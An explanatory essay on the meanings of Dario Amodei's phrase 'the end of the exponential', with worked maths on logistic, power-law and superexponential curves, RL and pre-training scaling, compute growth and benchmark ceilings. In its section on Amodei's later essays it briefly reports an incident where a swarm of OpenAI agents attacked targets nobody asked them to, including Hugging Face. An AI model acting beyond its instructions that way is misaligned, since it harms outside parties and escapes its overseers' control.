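# What "the end of the exponential" means in AI forecasts: levelling off or speeding up

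## What Amodei said, and the curves he might have meant

The phrase "the end of the exponential" comes from the debate about how fast artificial intelligence will improve. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used it in February 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. An exponential curve has no end, so Amodei must have meant something else, and people have interpreted his words in at least three ways.

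The saturation reading is that progress is about to level off. The arrival reading is that AI is about to reach the level of human experts across most cognitive work, whatever the curve does afterwards. The acceleration reading is that AI is about to cross a threshold beyond which it improves faster than the old trend. A government that expects arrival within three years has less time to make new laws than one that expects saturation.

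### The interview

Patel began by asking what had changed most since the two men last spoke, three years earlier. Amodei answered that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He said the models had gone from the level of a bright school pupil to that of a bright undergraduate and were starting on doctoral and professional work. In programming, he said, they were already beyond that. He was surprised that so few people had noticed "how close we are to the end of the exponential", and found it wild that they were still arguing over the same old political questions.

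He did not say what quantity was growing exponentially. School stages are ranks, so nobody can say whether the step from undergraduate to PhD is twice or half the size of the one before it. Readers have to infer what he meant from the rest of a long conversation.

Most of that conversation is about what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as AI that can use the interfaces people use for digital work, matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually, and can act on the physical world through other equipment. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to disruptions such as turmoil inside the companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to work that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission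 to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was much less worried about tasks whose results a program can score quickly and automatically, and he expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years. He was "almost sure" that AI would manage the hard-to-verify work too, because he already saw models generalising, or performing well on tasks unlike those in training, which he compared to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

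His shorter forecast was a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to two years, maybe one to three, which from February 2026 means early 2029 at the latest. Both forecasts' probabilities should be read as approximate, since he later gave the ten-year one as "99%, 95%". He also said that the country of geniuses did not exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

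Patel offered an alternative forecast from an imagined observer, who sees steady progress since 2012 and expects a human-like agent by 2035. This forecast is slower than Amodei's, but it doesn't include a plateau, and 2035 falls within Amodei's ten-year window. It is therefore consistent with his 90% claim and differs from his hunch, which was one to three years rather than about nine.

Patel's doubts came partly from a prediction Amodei had made three years earlier, that AI systems would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel granted that this had come true, but he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. He also couldn't see the large increase in new software that better coding tools ought to produce. He added that his questions in the earlier interview had assumed a decisive moment two or three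 years away, but over that time AI had simply improved and spread further.

Amodei replied, in part, that "arrival" comes in grades. In software, he distinguished models that write 90% of the lines of code, models that write all of them, models that do 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end (including setting up computing clusters, testing and writing memos), models that do all of today's tasks, and finally a world with 90% less demand for engineers. He said Anthropic and some other places had already reached the 90%-of-lines mark, which he called a very weak criterion. When a forecast mentions "human level" AI, it helps to know which of these grades the forecaster means.

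### Testing the three readings

Little besides the word "end" supports the saturation reading. Late in the interview, while discussing rivalry between states, Amodei said that the exponential of the underlying technology "will continue as it has before", and that models would keep getting smarter even after the country of geniuses exists. He expected the curve to have "distinguished points", levels at which something in the world changes, such as the point at which nuclear deterrence might stop being reliable. He acknowledged that extra intelligence could eventually be worth less, because once AI has solved human biology, the remaining problems may be abstruse mathematics of little consequence. But that would limit only the value of further progress, and he set the point aside before repeating that the exponential would go on.

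His reasons for expecting it to continue date back to a 2017 document he wrote, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, and some numerical stability. The best-known support for this view comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to the compute, data or parameters used. Researchers first found them in pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Amodei said that pre-training was still giving gains and that Anthropic now saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. Patel objected that no public scaling law exists for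 RL. Amodei could cite other companies' results on mathematics contests, but he gave his listeners no evidence beyond his own statement that the pattern held for a wide range of other tasks.

The best evidence for the arrival reading is an exchange about dates. Patel restated the claim as "we're hitting the end of the exponential" and asked what made Amodei think it was one year away and not ten. Amodei accepted that wording and answered with his odds on the country of geniuses, so both men were treating "the end" as a level that AI reaches. That level is the end of the stretch, from school pupil to expert, where AI can be measured against human attainments. The exponential itself continues past it. This is a loose use of "the end", and people understandably took it to mean a slowdown.

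Amodei's remarks partly support the acceleration reading. Patel asked why no company had pulled permanently ahead if good coding models really help to build better models. Amodei answered that the advantage was real but still small (he guessed a total speed-up of 15–20%) and that it was growing like a snowball. He summed up his view as "soft takeoff, soft, smooth exponentials", though steep ones. He also made fun of the extreme version, in which somebody extends the line and finds Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, around the sun nanoseconds after AI starts to improve itself. If AI contributes more to the rate of progress every half-year, the doubling time shrinks, and the growth is superexponential rather than exponential. Amodei didn't draw that distinction, but he described gradual acceleration with no sharp threshold.

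### The exponentials he did expect to bend

Some of the confusion probably arises because Amodei talked about several exponentials. One was Anthropic's revenue, which by his account went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, with a few billion more in January 2026. Revenue that grows tenfold a year doubles about every 3.6 months. He said that "obviously that curve can't go on forever", because GDP is finite, and guessed that the curve would bend somewhat within the year.

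Another was computing power. He estimated that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts of it in 2026 and that the figure was tripling each year, which would give something like 300 gigawatts in 2029. He thought AI might lift economic growth to 10–20% a year, but an economy growing at that rate cannot support a tripling of compute for long. Eventually, he said, companies would spend about as much on each new model as on the one before it, and improvement would come from better algorithms. This is the closest he came to describing a plateau in the interview, and he placed it in a later equilibrium, after the country of geniuses exists. The plateau would be in an input, and how far capability flattened with it would depend on how much of the progress had been coming from compute.

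Patel also pressed Amodei on why Anthropic was not buying far more compute if he believed his forecast. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to commit before it knows its revenue. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year on the assumption that revenue would grow tenfold for two more years, it would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. The answer is reasonable as business, but it also shows that he was not willing to stake the whole company on his hunch.

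### How others took the phrase, and what Amodei wrote next

Commentators split roughly along the lines of this ambiguity. SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* takes "end" to mean endgame, a phase in which AI reaches the top of every benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that people have tied to human ability. This is the arrival reading, and it fits the transcript. But a test score that has reached 100% stops rising, so on a chart of such scores arrival looks the same as saturation. The same article credits Amodei with three scaling laws, the third for computation done while a model is answering, but in the interview he discussed only pre-training and RL.

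The podcaster Emily Laird came closer to the saturation reading in *long live the exponential*. She tied the phrase to the rising cost of the old method of using more data, more compute and bigger models, and suggested that the next gains might come from research breakthroughs and from computation done when a model is used. In her account, only that method runs out, and she did not predict that AI would stop improving.

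Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had also allowed for a stall. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports a television interview in which she quoted that line from her colleagues. She said the team had believed every year that the pace could not last, but so far it had. She added that this was no guarantee and that Anthropic could be wrong. She did not say when or how the pace might slow.

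Dario Amodei kept using the word "exponential" as though the trend were continuing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that in only four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

By September his emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this process, called recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He concluded that companies should improve their models more slowly, first by admitting independent evaluators, then by coordinating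 among democracies, and then by coordinating globally.

Here Amodei states the acceleration reading outright. The statement is poor evidence for what he meant in February, when he was still talking about soft and smooth curves and a modest speed-up, but it shows that he had come to believe something stronger within seven months. He supported the claim with links to accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no growth rate, so a reader cannot tell how much faster "drastically" is.

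Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that everything was now happening faster and that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain". He proposed legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, which implies that he did not think AI had reached it. He still opposed a halt. If companies or governments acted on these proposals, a chart of capability against time could flatten because they chose to slow development, even if no technical ceiling was near.

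Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to the September essay ranging from "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that pacing is nowhere near enough. The suspicion of marketing applies to the interview too, since Amodei sells the product he is forecasting. A careful reading of his words can establish what he meant, but not whether he is right.

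### Four curves

Checking any of the readings against data requires knowing the shapes of the curves. Let y be the growing quantity and t be time.

In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the current size, and Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* defines it the same way. The formula is dy/dt = k·y, which gives y = y₀·e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k.

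Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K: dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K). While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As y nears K, that term shrinks toward zero and so does growth. The solution is y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t−m))), an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. At its midpoint, time m, y is half of K and the percentage growth rate is half of k. This is the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an epidemic as the standard example, since it spreads exponentially until it starts to run out of people to infect.

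A power law has the form y = a·t^n. Doubling t multiplies y by 2^n. The percentage growth rate is n/t, so it falls over time and each doubling of y takes longer than the last, but y has no ceiling.

Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. The doublings then last 1, 0.9, 0.81 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to ten years. The formula is y = (1 − t/10)^(−6.58), which goes to infinity at year ten. Princeton CITP explains that Vernor Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from the mathematical case where a growth rate becomes infinite. Not every superexponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time (e^(t²) doesn't), and in the real world some limit would stop the growth first.

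The table shows one curve of each kind. All four start at 1 and reach 2 after one year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 20. The power law grows as the cube of time, measured from 3.85 years before the table starts. The superexponential curve is the one just described.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Power law | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
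| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 415 |
| 8 | 256 | 19.1 | 29.2 | about 39,700 |

At year two the curves' values range from 3.5 to 4.3, so any noise in the measurements would make them impossible to tell apart. The logistic curve is by then halfway to its inflection point, which it passes just before year four. At year six the logistic and the power law nearly coincide, although the logistic is about to level off while the power law will keep growing indefinitely.

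This is why people disagree about which curve to fit. In the comments on *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong forum post, one commenter defended the exponential as a simple model with a limited scope. Another preferred the sigmoid, arguing that an exponential fails at some unspecified point, while a sigmoid makes the forecaster specify how growth will end, so people can see where the forecast went wrong.

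On ordinary linear axes, the exponential stays near zero and then climbs ever more steeply. The cube law looks similar but gentler, and the superexponential curve looks similar but steeper, until it becomes vertical. Only the logistic looks clearly different, and its S shape shows only once it is well past its midpoint. The "knee" where an exponential seems to take off is an artifact of linear axes, since it moves whenever someone extends the chart by a few years.

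The curves are much easier to tell apart on a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor. The exponential becomes a straight line, and the superexponential bends upwards. The logistic starts out nearly straight and then goes flat, while the power law keeps bending downwards but never becomes level. (The power law becomes straight if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too.) On such a chart, saturation would appear as a line going flat and acceleration as a line curving up. Arrival would appear as the trend crossing a horizontal line drawn at the level of a human expert, which can happen without the trend bending.

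### What goes on the vertical axis

All of this requires a number to plot, and Amodei did not give one. The debate mostly uses two measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, so that models can be compared even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

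Forecasters also have to choose the horizontal axis, which can show time or what developers put in. For the input, they often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any additional chips. Amodei told Patel that results in RL are "log-linear" in the length of training, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points to the score.

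## A plateau against compute and a plateau against time

Amodei's log-linear claim relates scores to the amount of training, whereas forecasts are about dates. Turning the claim into a forecast requires two curves. The returns curve gives capability as a function of effective compute, and the input curve gives effective compute as a function of time. Capability can level off over time if either curve flattens.

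The chain rule of calculus makes this exact. Let S be a capability score, t the time in years, and x the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so that x goes up by one each time compute grows tenfold. Then

dS/dt = (dS/dx) · (dx/dt)

The points gained per year equal the points gained per tenfold increase in compute, multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year. A plateau against compute means that dS/dx has fallen to about zero, so extra compute adds almost no points. A plateau against time requires only that the product be near zero, which can happen when compute stops growing, even if more compute would still add many points.

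### A worked example

Suppose the score on some test is a logistic function of x:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 26)))

The steepness is 2 per factor of ten in compute, and the midpoint is 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual sums and multiplications in a training run). The imaginary score is 12% at 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% at 10²⁶ and 88% at 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

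The climb from 12% to 88% therefore takes a hundredfold increase in compute. How long that takes depends entirely on the input curve.

| Growth of compute per year | Tenfold increases per year | Years from 12% to 88% | Fastest gain, in points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.70 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 2x | 0.30 | 6.6 | 15 |

The returns curve is the same in every row. If compute growth drops from 5x to 2x a year just as the score reaches 50%, the yearly gain falls at once from 35 points to 15, even though the technology is on the steepest part of its returns curve. Anyone looking at a chart of scores against dates might conclude that the technology was nearing its limit.

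The opposite mistake is also possible, because a large enough surge in spending could hide a plateau against compute for a while. At a score of 88%, a tenfold increase in compute adds points at less than half the rate it did at the midpoint. To keep the score rising by 35 points a year, developers would have to increase compute about 46-fold a year, and they couldn't fund that for long.

The example treats algorithms as fixed. If they improve too, effective compute could grow 5x a year through 2.5x more computation and algorithms that make each operation twice as effective.

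### Returns from pre-training

In pre-training, researchers usually fit a power law with an irreducible error:

L = E + a·C^(−b)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is training compute. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model gets because even a perfect reader could not always guess the next word. The term a·C^(−b) is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce.

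If E is 1.7, the removable part starts at 1.0 and b is 0.1 (all invented values), each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part by about 21%. The loss goes from 2.70 to 2.49, 2.33 and 2.20. Each step removes the same fraction of what is left, so the steps get smaller and the loss flattens towards 1.7, which looks like a plateau. Unlike a sigmoid, this curve has no midpoint after which the returns start to fall sharply.

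A power law against compute becomes an exponential against time if compute grows exponentially. In the example, 5x growth a year would shrink the removable error by about 15% every year. So progress may follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart over time because budgets are growing exponentially, and the line would bend if their growth rate changed. The effect of a given drop in loss on useful work depends on how one measures the work.

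### Returns from reinforcement learning

When Patel told Amodei that RL had no publicly known scaling law, one had been public for four months, although it came from runs much smaller than those behind the leading models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They set aside 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and recorded the pass rate R, the share of attempts that were correct. The curve they fitted is

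R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. With R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = 0.87, this formula gives the same curve as the one in the worked example. Khatri and colleagues chose a sigmoid over a power law because it gave more stable fits and because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

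The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The largest run took 100,000. The researchers fitted the curve to its first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the extrapolation closely matched the rest of the run.

Khatri and colleagues' most useful finding for this debate is that some changes to training raise the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function (the formula that turns rewards into adjustments of the model), using bigger batches of problems and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of its RL compute. Several popular techniques, such as different ways of averaging and normalising the training signal, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. It is somewhat unclear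 how much each choice contributes, because once the best choices had been combined into one recipe, undoing any one of them barely moved the ceiling.

So A describes one recipe, applied to one model and one set of problems. A run that levels off at 61% has reached a plateau against compute, but the next recipe may follow a new curve with a higher ceiling.

Amodei described RL returns as log-linear, which implies no ceiling. During a run, it is very hard to tell a log-linear trend from a logistic curve. In the worked example, a straight line through the midpoint stays within about 1.2 points of the logistic curve from 30% to 70%. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the line reaches 100% while the curve is at 88%.

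Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics plus some programming. Both shapes fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores. Predictions were reliable on mathematics and less reliable on programming and planning.

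Amodei's log-linear results are therefore equally compatible with a ceiling just beyond the range he was looking at and with no ceiling for a long way. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a logarithmic compute axis makes progress look healthy and steady even though each further step along it takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

### The temporary boost from RL

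The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that multiple in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers). One chart plots scores on AIME, a school mathematics contest, against RL training compute, and the other plots them against inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from roughly 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

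Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord then made what he called an educated guess that an equal gain from RL would take about a million times more RL compute. Part of his explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt in RL. In pre-training, it learns something from every word of the text, whereas in RL it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

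Ord argues that reasoning models improved quickly despite such poor returns because RL started from almost nothing. When a company uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, multiplying the RL compute by ten barely increases the total. The table shows this arithmetic with pre-training compute held fixed.

| RL compute relative to pre-training, before and after a tenfold increase | Total training compute grows by |
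|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09x |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8x |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2x |

RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only while its share of the total is rising, and that share can't exceed 100%. During that period, models improve faster than their total compute would suggest. Once the share stops rising, RL compute can grow no faster than the total, so capability improves more slowly over time even if the relationship between RL compute and capability hasn't changed.

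The gain in level from the boost would last. Suppose the boost halved the doubling time of some measure from seven months to three and a half for two years. The measure would end up about 11 times higher than on the old trend, then keep growing at the old pace. Forecasters would overestimate later progress if they extended the fast stretch, and underestimate it if they took the slowdown for a ceiling.

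The boost from scaling up RL should run out once RL compute catches up with pre-training compute. In an xAI chart for Grok 4, released in July 2025, it appeared to have done so already. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it. Epoch AI, explaining why GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, likewise argued that companies had been putting their limited compute into post-training (RL and the other steps after pre-training) because post-training was small and extra compute there brought large gains. It judged that this growth in post-training compute could not last much more than a year.

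Ord has since said he expects only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, since companies could afford a run of roughly that size, judging from GPT-4.5. He also noted that scores on a benchmark that doesn't account for cost may keep rising for a while simply because companies spend more on inference.

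Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The figure comes from a few points on a handful of charts, and outsiders don't know the details of the runs. Better algorithms can also change the slope. The best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of the total cost.

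Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, very roughly 5–10x a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (word fragments) of output to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, so the true fall in cost could be slower.

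Others dispute how much of the recent progress came from inference spending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model naturally uses more computation on longer tasks, just as a person would need more paid hours, so cost-effectiveness depends on the AI's cost relative to the human's. On that measure, the post tentatively attributes most of the gains in 2025 to better results at the same relative cost. In a separate analysis of METR's data, Redwood Research argues that Ord's method considerably overestimates what the models cost per hour.

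These objections affect estimates of how sharp the slowdown will be, but they don't change the arithmetic in the table, because a share that has risen from 1% to 100% cannot do so again. The end of the boost could be hard to notice if RL recipes are much more efficient than Ord assumed, or if companies find another kind of training that uses little compute at first and can be scaled up.

### Whether compute can keep growing

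Once RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute, growth in the total matters more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a company that trains for too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow roughly 3x a year instead of 5x. Epoch AI thinks this could slow compute growth after 2027, unless developers compensate by using more chips at once.

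The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly than 5x a year. An analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated 29 October 2026, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. At that rate, shown in the middle row of the first table, the climb from 12% to 88% takes five years instead of the 2.9 it takes at 5x.

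A single company's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the company takes a larger share of the chips, and the leading companies have been doing so. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5x a year from 2025 to 2027, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Gigawatts understate the growth in computation, since each generation of chips does more with the same power. But growth from taking a larger share of the world's chips also eventually runs out.

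The capacity of individual sites may also limit growth in compute. According to a copy of Epoch AI's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which Epoch AI expects a return to trend. This delay would look like a plateau on a chart of the largest sites, but it need not slow a company that spreads its work over several.

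These figures suggest that growth in compute is slowing from about 5x a year towards 2.5x or 3x. That is still very fast, and none of the figures shows compute levelling off. Companies also do not put all of their compute into bigger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes them using a lot of it for experiments that compare training recipes before a large run. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

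### What a slowdown would do to forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the two-curve reasoning to METR's time horizon. They start from the chain rule:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

All the growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the slope of the returns curve on log-log axes. γ is estimated at about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

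They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments and that computing power is what limits experiments. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon becomes proportional to the growth rate of that total, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. For instance, a drop in compute growth from 3x to 2.5x a year would lengthen the doubling time by about a fifth.

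The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old compute trend continued. For a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. By the same logic, the delays would be shorter if the time horizon is now doubling faster than every seven months, the baseline in the forecast, because more of the progress would happen before 2028.

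How far to trust this depends partly on whether γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. Part of the levelling disappeared once they corrected for the ratio of data to model size. With compute growth slowing as well, allowing for the slight levelling that remained increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

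The other is the assumption about experiments. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve the algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. The three acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. When they added human staff to the model as a second input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, close to the original 50%. But they did not model AI systems doing the research, which Amodei said in September 2026 was starting to happen. If he is right, and if research labour can make up for scarce computing power, their forecast is too slow.

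### What outsiders cannot check

The obvious way to tell a plateau against compute from a plateau against time is to plot the leading models' scores against the effective compute that went into them. Outsiders cannot do this for most recent models because developers no longer publish the compute figures. Epoch AI's counts cover only models whose training compute it can estimate. The comparison is even harder to make for RL. OpenAI left the absolute amounts of compute off the axes when it first published the o1 charts, and Ord notes that companies often treat such training curves as confidential.

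Suppose a new model scores 60% on the imaginary test, a year after the last one scored 50%. On the returns curve used above, that gain takes only 1.6 times more effective compute, so progress would speed up if the company bought more chips. On a curve a quarter as steep, the same gain takes about 6.5 times more, and returns are already poor. The two scores are equally consistent with both curves.

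Nobody can measure the contribution of algorithms directly either. Whitfill and colleagues inferred it by subtracting the growth of compute from the growth the time horizon seemed to require, and got about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2x to 37x. At the low end, most of the growth in effective compute has come from chips, so a hardware slowdown would slow progress sharply. At the high end, most of it has come from better methods, though these may have depended on experiments that used a lot of chips.

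Openly available models allow cleaner tests because researchers can train them further and count every GPU-hour, as Cheng and colleagues did. The leading companies use far more compute and secret training recipes, and their models may plateau at a different level of performance.

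## How the choice of performance measure shapes the curve

Like the imaginary test, every real test that reports a percentage has a ceiling of 100%. A model that already gets 98 questions in 100 right can gain only two more points. Its score has to flatten even if its underlying ability is growing exponentially, so a plateau on a chart may come from the test's ceiling rather than a slowdown in the AI's progress.

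### Why percentages flatten

Statisticians often describe a test question by its difficulty, d, and a test-taker by an ability, θ. The chance of a right answer is then

p = σ(θ − d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by e, or about 2.7. Suppose a model's ability starts equal to the questions' difficulty and rises by one unit a year. Its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to about one, even though ability keeps rising at the same rate. Scores near zero also change little as ability rises, so a model can improve for years before it answers anything correctly.

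When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A chart of the tier's top scores will now stay flat, whether or not AI keeps getting better at mathematics.

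A harder test restarts the curve near zero. The ARC Prize Foundation sets puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find difficult, and it has tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three generations of them. The model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, about 77% on ARC-AGI-2 and, in a preview version, 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026. That spring, AI seemed to be approaching a ceiling on ARC-AGI-2 but to have barely started on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the foundation's standard conditions, so that curve is now heading for a plateau too.

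Tracking progress for longer than a single test stays useful requires a scale that covers many levels of difficulty. METR's time horizon and the ECI are meant to provide one.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

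To find out how long each task takes a person, METR had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

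For each AI, they then fitted this formula to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the AI's chance of completing it. Fitting the curve means choosing h and β to match the passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

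The formula is easier to read as odds. With natural logarithms, it becomes

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

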